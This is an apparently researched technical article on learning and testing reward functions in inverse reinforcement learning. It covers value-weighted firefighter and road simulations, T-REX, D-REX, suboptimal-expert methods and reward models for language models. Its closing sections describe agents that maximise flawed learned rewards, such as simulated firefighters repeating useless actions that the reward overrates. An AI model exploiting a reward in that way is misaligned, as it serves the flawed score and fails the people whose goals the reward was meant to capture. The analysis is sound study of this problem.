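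Return and regret can also disagree when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high return, but it is still a bad decision, so it also has high regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that the instructions influence which they choose. A tester should therefore tell the judges which to consider and score the learned function by the same criterion.

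Human errors also limit the score any function can reach. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, half of those will be wrong, and a perfect function will score only 95%. Muslimani and colleagues note that people find it harder to distinguish similar trajectories than very different ones, so the limit is probably lower for a test with many similar pairs.

The tester can estimate this limit by asking the judge the same questions twice. A judge who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will give the same answer both times on about 90% of the pairs. A judge who remembers the first answers would look more reliable than they are, so some time should pass between the two rounds.

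Asking a person the same question repeatedly also helps to separate errors from priorities that differ from the simulator's. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people rated the movements of simulated robots and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns in the simulator. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratings captured preferences missing from the simulator's rewards, though some of the differences could equally be noise. If a person repeatedly gives the same answer and it contradicts the simulator, noise is an unlikely explanation, and the learned function should match the person's ranking.

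## What the firefighter and road-network experiments found

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their two-stage method on the simulated building fire and the road network. On average, the learned functions ordered over 99% of test pairs correctly in the fire and between 95% and 99.8% on the roads. Most of the errors came from the grounding in the fire and from the weights on the roads.

The figures below are averages over ten runs of each experiment. The accuracies come from the test described earlier, which used 1,000 random pairs and a tie tolerance of 0.04.

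### The burning building

Five features describe the state of the building fire: the fire's intensity, the number of occupants, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's health. Together they make 400 states. The firefighter can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or update their knowledge, and each action has a fixed result. The accepted manuscript of the article gave 1,200 states and seven actions, apparently because it also included the building's floors and moves between them. Both versions report the same results.

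The experts were six soft-optimal firefighters whose weights on professionalism ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with the remaining weight on proximity. The table shows how well the method recovered these weights. It also shows the accuracy of the learned grounding with the true weights, and the accuracy of the full method, which learned both the grounding and the weights.

| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Learned weights | Accuracy, true weights | Accuracy, learned weights |
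|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.001, 1.000 | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800, 0.201 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Every learned weight was within 0.002 of the true one. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the algorithm the true value rewards, the learned weights matched the true ones to three decimal places and the accuracy was "practically 1". With the true weights and the learned grounding, the accuracy fell to between 98.7% and 99.5%, so the remaining errors come mainly from the grounding. The full method scored slightly higher than the true weights for four of the six firefighters, but this is probably chance, because the accuracies typically varied by about one percentage point between runs.

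The grounding was harder to learn in the firefighter experiment than in the road-network one because the value of a firefighting action depends on the situation. It helped that the neural network's output was limited to the range of the true rewards, −1 to 1, which kept the two values on the right scale relative to each other. With human judgements, nobody would know the right range in advance.

The algorithm recovered the weights precisely even though firefighters with opposite priorities behaved fairly similarly. The one who cared only about professionalism averaged 4.91 on professionalism and 2.92 on proximity, while the one who cared only about proximity averaged 4.25 and 3.50. The algorithm could detect much smaller differences than these because it had the experts' exact visit frequencies. If those frequencies were estimated from 1,000 observed trajectories, the weight would typically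 be off by roughly 0.05, about 25 times the largest error in the table.

The learned policies also imitated the experts closely. Their average totals on each value differed from the experts' by at most about 0.02, which is within sampling error. The article reports that visits to each combination of state and action differed by less than 0.005 on average. This limit is looser than it sounds, because across 2,000 combinations the differences could total up to ten visits, in trajectories of at most 50 actions.

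### The road network

The road network consists of 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. Drivers start from different places and travel to a fixed destination. Besides sustainability and efficiency, they care about comfort, which the simulation measures by a penalty that is higher on faster roads. Ten drivers weight these values differently, and each always takes a route that is best by their own weights.

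The learned grounding ordered every test pair correctly for all ten sets of true weights, so any ranking errors by the full method must come from the learned weights. Learning the grounding was easy because each value reward is one of the network's three inputs.

In the next table, "misplaced weight" is the share of the total weight that the algorithm put on the wrong values, calculated from the published averages.

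| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Misplaced weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 22% | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 15% | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 14% | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 10% | 98.1% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 6% | 99.0% |
| 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.615, 0.007, 0.377 | 5% | 98.6% |
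| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 5% | 99.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 2% | 99.2% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 2% | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 2% | 99.8% |

In every run, the difference between the expert's visits and the learner's fell to zero, so the learned policy took the same routes as the driver from every starting point, except where two routes were equally good. But the function learned from the driver in the first row misordered one test pair in twenty. It gives fuel 15% of the weight, although that driver doesn't care about fuel.

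The algorithm could not correct this, because its updates stop once the learner's routes match the driver's. Many combinations of weights reproduce those routes, so the learned weights depend on where the search began.

For the driver with equal weights, the learned weights in the table are almost correct, but the accuracy is only 98.3%, and it varied more between runs than any other driver's. The likely reason is that the table gives averages over runs, and the weights from a typical run were further from the true ones. If one run puts too much weight on sustainability and another puts too little, the errors cancel in the average, but both runs still misorder pairs.

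Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors in the weights to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. They point out that the errors on sustainability and efficiency tend to offset each other. Comfort, which often conflicts with the other two values, was easier to learn. Its weight was off by at most 0.075, for the driver with the lowest accuracy.

The fuel and time rates for different types of road only partly fit this explanation. Over the same distance, a residential street does take more fuel and time than a primary road. But a primary road is the fastest type and still takes more fuel than a secondary or tertiary road. Across the six types of road, weighted equally, the correlation between fuel and time is only about 0.3. Much of their correlation across whole trips must therefore come from distance, which increases both.

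Some of the misordered pairs may be harmless. The tolerance for ties affected up to 7% of comparisons, so the 5% error rate for the first driver could include many pairs that are tied under one function and just outside the tolerance under the other. The article doesn't report how many errors were of this kind or how large the true differences were.

Some of the published averages are also hard to explain. The driver with weights of 0.67 on comfort and 0.33 on efficiency averages −8.340 on comfort and −5.047 on efficiency, for a weighted total of −7.25. The driver who cares only about comfort averages −7.176 and −5.338, which would total −6.57 under the first driver's weights. That is a better total, which shouldn't happen if the first driver always takes the best route, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance differences in starting points. One possible explanation is that recordings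 stopped after 50 segments, before some of the comfort-only trips had reached their destination, which would make those trips score better than if they had been completed. Unfinished trips would also complicate the ranking test, because they can rank above trips that reach the destination.

### Would the wrong weights also have scored well?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the accuracies that the learned functions generalise to suboptimal trajectories in both simulations. In the firefighter simulation, the weights are stronger evidence than the accuracy, because if both the weights and the value rewards are nearly correct, the ranking must be nearly correct too, however easy the test was.

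The conclusion for the road network depends much more on the test, because several of the learned weights were wrong. The article reports no score for a deliberately poor function, such as one with equal weights or one that uses a single value, so we don't know how close to 95% a function could get without observing the driver. For two of the drivers, accuracy was about 98% even though about a seventh of the weight was on the wrong values, which suggests that a function can score well on this test with inaccurate weights.

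Forgiving tests are likely when the values rise and fall together on the test trajectories. The article doesn't report this correlation, but the reward rules give a reason to expect it. These are the rules for the firefighters:

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | 1, minus 0.2 for each level of fire and 0.1 if knowledge is good | 1 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
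| Attack the fire aggressively | 0.6 if equipment is ready, otherwise 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | 1 | −0.5 |
| Any of these when there is nothing left to do | −1 | −1 |
| Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated | −1 | −1 |

Professionalism and proximity give conflicting assessments of useful actions but the same assessment of wasted ones. For example, two firefighters might each face a moderate fire (level 2), with two people to evacuate, no equipment ready and poor knowledge of the building. A careful firefighter learns more about the building, prepares the equipment, contains the fire in two steps and then evacuates both people. This scores 4.9 on professionalism and 1.8 on proximity. A hasty firefighter evacuates both people immediately and then puts out the fire with one aggressive attack, which scores 1.5 on professionalism and 2.5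 on proximity. The hasty trajectory ranks higher only when the weight on professionalism is below 0.17.

If the hasty firefighter tries to evacuate the empty building once more before attacking the fire, the wasted action lowers the hasty trajectory's scores to 0.5 and 1.5. The careful trajectory is then better on both values, so it ranks first under every set of weights.

A firefighter in the same situation who picks each action at random needs an average of about 10.6 actions to put out the fire and empty the building, and wastes about 5.5 of them. The number of wasted actions has a standard deviation between 5 and 6, while the useful actions make much smaller differences to the totals, so the two values have a correlation of roughly 0.98 across trajectories. If the scores were normally distributed, a function that used only the wrong value would order about 94% of pairs correctly.

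That calculation assumes that each trajectory ends when the job is done. The article describes trajectories of 50 actions, but the experts' average totals are positive, which would be impossible if they had lost value on dozens of useless actions after finishing. If random trajectories ran for all 50 actions, almost every random firefighter would eventually finish the job, and two trajectories from the same start would contain similar numbers of useless actions. The weights would then matter more for those pairs. Across different starts, the values would still tend to rise together, because more of the 50 actions would be useful when the building had more people in it.

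On the roads, extra distance has a similar effect to wasted actions. Each segment's fuel use, time and discomfort are calculated by multiplying a rate for the type of road by the segment's length, so a long detour tends to be worse on all three values. The effect is probably strongest for fuel and time. The highest fuel rate is 3.6 times the lowest, and the highest time rate is 4.7 times the lowest, so a large difference in distance can easily outweigh the choice of roads. For discomfort, the highest rate is 30 times the lowest. A long trip on quiet streets can therefore be more comfortable than a short one on primary roads, and a wrong weight on comfort should cause more errors.

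The second 2026 paper, in which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a slightly different version of the fire scenario, gives some support for this inference. They suspected that different weights in that version expressed "very similar or equal qualitative preferences" over the available trajectories. The two most similar sets of priorities each algorithm learned disagreed on an average of only about 5% to 16% of test pairs, depending on the algorithm. But the trajectories in those pairs were mostly close to the best available, so the figures can't be applied to random trajectories.

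The test's difficulty also depends on how random the test trajectories were, but the article says only that they were "randomly selected". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues may have drawn them from the same mostly random policies that supplied the comparisons for the grounding. If so, most test pairs would compare two aimless trajectories, and few would include a purposeful but wrong one. The test would also resemble the data used to learn the grounding, which would make the firefighters' grounding look more reliable than it might be on other trajectories.

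The code for both experiments is public, so anyone could check these points without training anything. They could draw test pairs with the original procedure and total each trajectory's true value rewards to see how closely the values are correlated and how often they conflict. They could then rank each pair using equal weights, each value alone, and the number of steps, and check how often each ranking matches each expert's true order.

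If equal weights scored 94% for the first driver in the road table, observing that driver would have improved the ranking very little. If the values conflicted on only a tenth of the pairs, with no ties, the learned function's overall score of 95% would mean it did no better than chance on those pairs.

### The authors' own caution

In the second paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the first but are more cautious about learning from behaviour. They call it "risky" because the learned rewards may separate the best behaviour from the rest and still fail to evaluate suboptimal choices. This warning is consistent with the earlier claim because it concerns learning the value rewards from behaviour, whereas the first article learned them from comparisons. The first article's conclusion includes the same condition, stating that inverse reinforcement learning seems to recover the right order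 once the value rewards are correct.

The road experiment shows that correct value rewards aren't always enough to determine an expert's weights. The firefighters sometimes chose second-best actions, and the learner could infer their weights from how often they did so. The drivers never chose second-best actions, and their weights stayed uncertain. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the number of values, so they don't isolate the effect of the expert's errors. A direct test would use soft-optimal drivers on the same roads and check whether the learned weights and the ranking improved.

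Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted sum and the shared grounding limit their results. In addition, their simulated agents consider other motives only to break ties, whereas a real driver might take a worse route out of habit or to avoid a difficult junction.

The researchers expect observations of real behaviour to be fairly easy to collect, but regard the human comparisons needed for the grounding as scarcer. They have tried a related method on real data, but only for single decisions. They have not tested either stage on real sequences of decisions, and they say it is still unclear how far the simulated results would carry over.

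## Neural reward functions trained on expert, ranked and imperfect behaviour

In the firefighter and road experiments, only two or three weights had to be learned from expert behaviour, because the value rewards were already specified. Many tasks have no such rewards. Someone who trains a robot to clean windows, for example, may be unable to list every value that matters, let alone score each movement on all of them. The usual alternative is a neural network that takes a state and outputs a single reward, with thousands of parameters instead of a few weights. This makes poor trajectories harder to rank, because good and poor trajectories are no longer scored with the same few weights, which can be learned from expert behaviour.

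### High rewards only near the demonstrations

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined how maximum entropy training affects such a network. In the paper's simplest task, a point moves across a plane towards a goal at the centre, and the data are four demonstrations of five steps each. Maximum entropy methods learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low everywhere else. A useful reward would rise as the point approaches the goal from any direction.

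The update rule for the weights may explain why. It raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the learner, and lowers it where the learner goes more often. With only two or three weights, each change also affects the score of every other state. A large network can raise the reward along the demonstrated paths and leave it almost flat across the rest of the plane. A trajectory that stops just short of the goal, off the X, then scores about the same as one that wanders to the edge.

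BC-IRL instead improves a policy slightly on the current reward, then measures how far the policy's actions differ from the expert's in the demonstrated states. It differentiates through the policy's improvement to calculate how each reward parameter contributed to that difference, and adjusts the parameter. The policy explores many states that the expert never visited, and the reward has to guide it in those states too. On the point task, this produced a bowl-shaped reward that follows the distance to the goal across the whole plane.

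Szot and colleagues then trained new policies on the learned rewards, from starting points outside the demonstrated range. The final squared distance to the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.36 with an exact version of the maximum entropy method, and 0.53 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a neural approximation of it. The averages for the two maximum entropy methods come from only three training runs, whose results varied widely. With three times as much training, the policy using AIRL's reward also got close to the goal, at 0.08. AIRL's reward therefore peaked nearly in the right place, and its main defect was that it didn't distinguish between states far from the demonstrations.

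The gap also appeared in a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm learned from 100 demonstrations to reach targets inside a 0.2-metre cube. Both rewards worked well for targets in that cube. When the cube grew to 0.55 metres, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time, against 34% for AIRL's. A policy that copied the expert's actions succeeded 35% of the time, so AIRL's reward had no advantage over imitation on this test.

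These success rates measure whether a reward leads to the goal, not whether it ranks failures correctly. The bowl-shaped reward would rank two failed attempts by how close they came to the goal, which suits this task. But if one arm missed its target harmlessly and another broke a glass before missing, four perfect demonstrations would contain no evidence about the glass, whichever method trained the network.

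### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Another approach is to change the data. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. All of them may be poor. The network learns much as in stage one of the two-stage method, with the Bradley-Terry formula, but each label says only which trajectory is better. If τ′ ranks above τ, the loss for that pair is

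L = −log [exp R(τ′) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′))]

The loss is 0.69 when the two predicted returns are equal, 0.31 when the better trajectory's predicted return is higher by 1, and 0.13 when it is higher by 2.

A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is compatible with any expert but can't satisfy a strict ranking of any two trajectories. Its training loss is 0.69 per pair, and any change that puts the better trajectory slightly ahead lowers that loss. Any other constant reward also ties trajectories of equal length, but when lengths differ it can fit some rankings by favouring longer or shorter trajectories. This is one reason to compare fragments of equal length, as T-REX usually does.

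In the experiments on simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues saved a learning agent's policy at regular intervals and recorded a 1,000-step trajectory from each saved version. They ranked the trajectories by true return and trained T-REX on only the worst ones, sometimes as few as nine. Nine trajectories make only 36 pairs, so they cut the trajectories into 50-step fragments and drew 5,000 pairs of fragments, labelling each fragment by the rank of its whole trajectory. Some labels were wrong, since a poor trajectory can contain a good stretch, but having many pairs helped keep the networks, each with more than 130,000 weights, from overfitting.

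Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on a wide range of trajectories, including some far better than any in training. In five of eight Atari video games, the predictions remained accurate well above the demonstrated range. They were less accurate in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, and for Ant, one of the walking robots. In Pong, the network predicted higher returns for long games that neither side clearly won. Brown and colleagues plotted the results but did not report the share of pairs ranked correctly.

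T-REX's good predictions above its training range are impressive, but the question here is how to rank poor trajectories. T-REX was trained on a ranking of many such trajectories, so its success shows that a network can learn their order from a ranking, but not that it can infer the order from good behaviour.

T-REX does not need a perfect ranking. In a test on a hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari games and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These answers agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, yet the resulting policies still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. However, beating the demonstrator does not show that the learned reward ranks trajectories accurately. In Q\*bert, T-REX's policy beat the demonstrator even though its reward predicted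 returns poorly.

### Making rankings out of noise

Ranking demonstrations takes people's time, and equally good demonstrations may have no meaningful order. D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), creates its own ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones. It assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse, so a trajectory with 25% random actions ranks above one with 50%. It then uses the T-REX loss to learn a reward function from the ranked trajectories. In the Atari experiments, five noise levels with 20 trajectories each gave 100 trajectories that no person had to rank.

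The assumption held well on average, as returns fell almost steadily as noise increased for two simulated robots and seven games. In every game except Pong, policies trained on the learned rewards also beat policies rewarded with one point per step, so the learned rewards contained more than a bonus for staying alive.

The learner can infer much less from noise about which mistakes are worse, because random errors don't depend on how bad the actions are. If noise means choosing one of the four routes at random, the highway driver takes the detour and the mountain pass equally often at every noise level, so the automatic ranking can't order them. In longer tasks, D-REX can learn that ten mistakes are usually worse than two, and that certain mistakes have lasting effects, such as a fall. Its training data still includes no purposeful bad behaviour, which can be worse than random behaviour.

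Several later methods also ranked trajectories by noise, but tried to estimate how much worse each noise level is. Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), from 2021, assumes that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise rises. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRASRL, which assumes that the difference in return between two trajectories is proportional to the difference between the policies that produced them. Li and colleagues prove only that the policy difference sets an upper limit on the difference in average return, so two very different policies could still be equally good.

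They also measured the correlation between predicted and true returns. The table adds the pairwise accuracy these correlations would imply under a normal distribution, calculated with the formula used earlier.

| Method | HalfCheetah: correlation | Implied accuracy | Hopper: correlation | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-REX | 0.900 | 86% | 0.412 | 64% |
| SSRR | 0.986 | 95% | 0.822 | 81% |
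| DRASRL | 0.989 | 95% | 0.884 | 85% |

The improvement on Hopper is large, but the trajectories included the networks' own training data, and most of the 100 unseen ones were better than any in training. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the newer methods rank unfamiliar poor trajectories correctly.

### Using experts who fall short

Someone who can't rank individual trajectories may still know roughly how good each demonstrator is. A racing team, for example, knows which of its drivers are professionals, test drivers or beginners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts with one optimal expert and adds others, each with a known upper limit on how far it falls short of optimal.

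Suppose the optimal expert always takes action a in the three-action state from earlier, so the costs of b and c could be anything. A second agent always takes b, and we know that it falls short by at most 2. The cost of b is then at most 2. If the second agent takes b only half the time and a otherwise, the limit on b's cost rises to 4, because the agent pays that cost only half the time. For any action that the optimal expert avoids, the general limit is

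cost of the action ≤ shortfall limit / (expected visits to the state × probability of the action)

An imperfect expert is therefore most informative when it often acts differently from the optimal one and still does nearly as well. An expert that copies the optimal one adds no information, and neither does one whose shortfall limit is very loose. In this example nobody takes c, so there is no limit on how bad it could be. Poiani and colleagues also prove that the learner may need many more samples to use the extra information when the imperfect experts choose among their actions at random.

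Upper limits alone still don't order the mistakes. To show that b is better than c, we would also need a lower limit, for example that a third agent, which always takes c, falls short by at least 3.

Kim and colleagues dropped the optimal expert from this approach, and their 2026 paper also gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for another demonstrator to help. The new demonstrator spends time on combinations of state and action that earlier demonstrators haven't tried, and the limit on its shortfall is low enough. If earlier demonstrators have tried 50 combinations and the new one spends 20% of its time on others, a limit below 0.2/50, or 0.004, is low enough, on a scale where the rewards for all combinations add up to 1.

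They give two guarantees about the best policy. The first applies if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal expert and their limits are tight. The second applies if every seriously wrong reward function violates at least one demonstrator's limit, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. They also construct data sets on which maximum entropy and ranking-based methods, including the kind used in T-REX, keep a fixed error even as the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight.

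A grid world with 20 shortcuts illustrates the guarantee that does not require a good demonstrator. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the rest. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. This error, ideally zero, fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20 using their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 using maximum entropy training. To avoid returning a constant reward, their method chooses the reward function with the largest gap between the average demonstrator and a policy assumed to be much worse, which in effect adds a comparison with poor behaviour to the demonstrations.

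IRLEED, introduced by Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, models each demonstrator as soft-optimal for the true reward plus a personal bias. It estimates the shared reward, the biases and the noise levels together, without rankings or known limits, and gives more weight to more precise demonstrators. However, behaviour depends only on the sum of the true reward and the bias. If every driver in the data overrates speed by the same amount, the method cannot tell this bias from a genuine priority.

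### Demonstrations and preference tests in language models

Researchers can test ranking directly on language models because they already have large sets of response pairs in which the better response is known. A response is a trajectory whose starting state is the prompt and whose actions are pieces of text, so both responses in a pair start from the same state.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a reward for a language model's responses from demonstrations, without collecting preference labels. The method alternates between improving the model on the current reward and updating the reward. The theoretical update raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own responses, just as the weight update in stage two compares the expert with the learner. In practice, the method treats each demonstration as preferred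 to one of the model's responses and uses a T-REX-style loss.

Zeng and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and used demonstrations from UltraChat, a set of high-quality dialogues. They tested the learned reward on RewardBench, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes as the first benchmark for reward models, scored by accuracy on pairs of responses, averaged over categories. The table compares the learned reward with the starting model and with an implicit reward they extracted from SPIN, an earlier method that trains only a policy.

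| Category | Starting model | Learned reward, two rounds | SPIN, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% | 22.4% |
| Harder chat | 50.1% | 62.7% | 52.1% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% | 52.0% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% | 29.1% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.8% | 38.9% |

An average gain of 14 points without any preference labels is substantial, given that guessing scores 50%. But the learned reward scored below chance on safety, possibly because helpful dialogues contain few requests that a model should refuse. Training on them may therefore have led the reward to favour any full answer. If so, this is the same problem as in the broken glass example.

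The benchmark is also easier than its successor, *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower on average (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Because each pair in the original benchmark contains a preferred response, a good score doesn't necessarily mean that a reward can order two bad responses.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a test on summaries, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The reward's accuracy on held-out human preferences rose over successive rounds. This is weaker evidence that demonstrations are enough, because the 10,000 demonstrated summaries came from a larger model that had been trained on human preferences.

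In an experiment with poor demonstrators, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to score responses to arithmetic problems that require up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one tool and made incorrect calls to the other four. The test compared a perfect response with one containing at most one wrong call. Averaged over different numbers of demonstrators, their method gave the perfect response a higher score 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy training. A constant reward would achieve 50% on this test.

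Maximum entropy training did worse than chance because it treats frequent behaviour as good. When the data include all five demonstrators, four of them use any given tool incorrectly. The test covers only perfect or nearly perfect responses, but it shows that adding demonstrations can reinforce a wrong ranking if the learner misjudges their quality.

### More demonstrations or a few comparisons

People often produce demonstrations in the course of what they already do, but they have to stop and judge to produce comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists noise, ambiguity, high labelling costs and privacy among the problems of collecting preferences. It adds that demonstrations and other kinds of feedback can be richer, especially for personal or open-ended tasks.

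Even so, a few comparisons can be more useful than any number of repeated demonstrations, as with a highway driver who always takes the best route. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues calculate that even random comparisons would each halve the volume of possible weights, as Shi and Knox's specially designed pairs roughly do. They acknowledge, however, that nobody can draw such ideal comparisons in practice.

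The advantage is smaller if the driver is soft-optimal. About 60 ordinary trips were enough to rank the pass above the detour with reasonable confidence. If the driver's answers to questions are as noisy as the driver's route choices, each answer would be right only 66% of the time, because the two routes have such close returns. Reaching the same confidence would then take about 35 answers. Sixty trips that the driver was going to make anyway would probably be easier to collect than 35 answers about two roads the driver never uses.

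That calculation depends on a correct grounding and a known level of noise. A neural reward has neither the grounding nor the small set of shared weights, so it needs comparisons for each important kind of failure. This can require many answers. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and collecting six answers for each pair, as in the Atari experiments, would take 396 answers per game.

It therefore makes sense to start with demonstrations, preferably in varied environments, and use comparisons for what the demonstrations don't settle. Adding noise can automatically generate the easy pairs, such as a competent drive and an aimless one. Human judgments are more useful for comparing purposeful trajectories with different faults, such as a fast drive on an icy road and a safe drive that arrives an hour late.

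## Why accurate ranking does not guarantee good behaviour

An agent trained to maximise a learned function's score can behave terribly even when the function orders nearly all test pairs correctly. The opposite happened in the road network, where the learned functions reproduced the drivers' routes but misordered up to 5% of test pairs.

### One error at the top

A perfect ranking puts the best trajectory first, but misplacing a single trajectory can put the worst one first instead. Suppose a function orders 1,000 trajectories correctly except for the worst, which it gives the highest score. It misorders only the 999 pairs that include that trajectory, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is 99.8%. An agent that maximises the score will still choose the worst trajectory every time.

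The test set may not contain the overrated trajectory, in which case the accuracy would be 100%. Test pairs usually come from ordinary or random behaviour, whereas an agent in training tries many trajectories and keeps whatever scores highest. It therefore tends to find the trajectories that the function overrates most, even if they are rare. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 is badly overrated. The highest-scoring of four random trajectories will then be an overrated one 0.4% of the time, compared with 63% of the time for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

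The damage depends on how well the data cover the agent's choices. A policy's regret is the best average return available minus the policy's own, both under the true rewards. Take an agent that makes a single choice, and let ε be the typical error of the learned scores over the data (the root mean square). If an option makes up a share d of the data, its own error can't exceed ε/√d, because a larger one would push the typical error above ε. The agent picks the option with the highest learned score, so

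regret ≤ ε/√d(chosen option) + ε/√d(best option)

With ε equal to 0.1 and two options that each make up a quarter of the data, the regret is at most 0.4. If the chosen option makes up only 1/10,000 of the data, the bound rises to about 10, and if it never occurs in the data, there is no bound.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Pointwise or Pairwise* for data with several rated responses to each prompt. They first subtract the average error for each prompt, because an error that raises every response's score equally doesn't affect which one is chosen. Learning from differences between responses removes this shared error but can make the estimates noisier.

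*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies best-of-N selection, which generates N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. It proves that on some problems, every method of picking from a small number of candidates has at least a certain amount of regret. This minimum grows with the scoring error and with how poorly the original model covers the good responses. Generating more candidates makes a good response more likely to appear, but it does the same for an overrated one.

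The weights of an aggregation function are less exposed to this problem, provided the grounding is correct. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the learned ones, τ\* the best trajectory and τ̂ the one the agent picks. Because τ̂ scores at least as high as τ\* under the learned weights, the loss has a limit:

w · (Φ(τ\*) − Φ(τ̂)) ≤ (w − ŵ) · (Φ(τ\*) − Φ(τ̂))

If the highway driver's learned weight on efficiency were 0.75 instead of 2/3, the agent would take the city centre and lose 0.07, which is within the limit of 0.09. Small errors in the weights therefore cause only small losses, even on trajectories that nobody tested, unless the trajectories' totals differ enormously. Losses are not limited in this way when a neural network supplies the value rewards, because its errors can be large on unfamiliar trajectories.

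### Firefighters who waste most of their time

The second 2026 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues contains an example. They simulated 15 firefighters, three for each of five sets of priorities. Of each firefighter's 200 trajectories, 80% came from a nearly optimal policy that acted at random 10% of the time, and the rest came from a random policy. The researchers held out half of the firefighters' comparisons, on each value and overall, for testing.

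They compared three algorithms that learn the value rewards and the weights together. One uses only the fixed comparisons. The other two, the existing PbMORL and their own SVSL-P, also collect new comparisons during policy training.

The main measure of the resulting policies was hypervolume. With two values, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its average totals on those values. Each point covers the rectangle between itself and a reference point, here (0, 0), and the hypervolume is the total area covered. For example, policies with totals of (5, 2) and (3, 4) cover areas of 10 and 12 that overlap by 6, so their hypervolume is 16. A policy with a total of zero or less on either value covers no area.

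The table also gives the largest loss, which is the furthest that weighted return falls below that of the best available policies under any choice of weights. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Source of the reward | Test pairs ordered correctly | Hypervolume | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | 91.5% | 0 | 45.1 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 35.35 | 0.67 |
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 38.98 | 0.12 |
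| True rewards | – | 40.52 | 0 |

PbMORL and the algorithm with fixed comparisons differ in accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. Yet PbMORL's policies came fairly close to the best available, while the algorithm with fixed comparisons never produced a policy that scored above zero on both values.

The largest loss among those policies was 45. The reward rules limit a firefighter's weighted return to about 9, so this loss implies a return of about −36 or less. An episode has at most 50 steps, so most of the actions must have scored −1 on both values, as useless actions do.

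Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that the learned rewards failed to generalise to the environment's dynamics. This could happen, for example, if the network scores a useless action slightly above zero in a state where the firefighter can stay. At 0.2 per step, repeating the action 40 times would add 8 to the learned return, about as much as completing the whole job would. A random policy keeps switching between five actions, so it almost never produces such a trajectory, and the comparisons would be unlikely to reveal the error.

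The failure probably came from the grounding rather than the weights, since the learned value rewards ordered only about 86% of test pairs correctly on each value. The learned functions passed both tests in the earlier firefighter experiment, which had far more comparisons and labels that gave the exact size of each difference.

### Robots that scored well on the wrong measure

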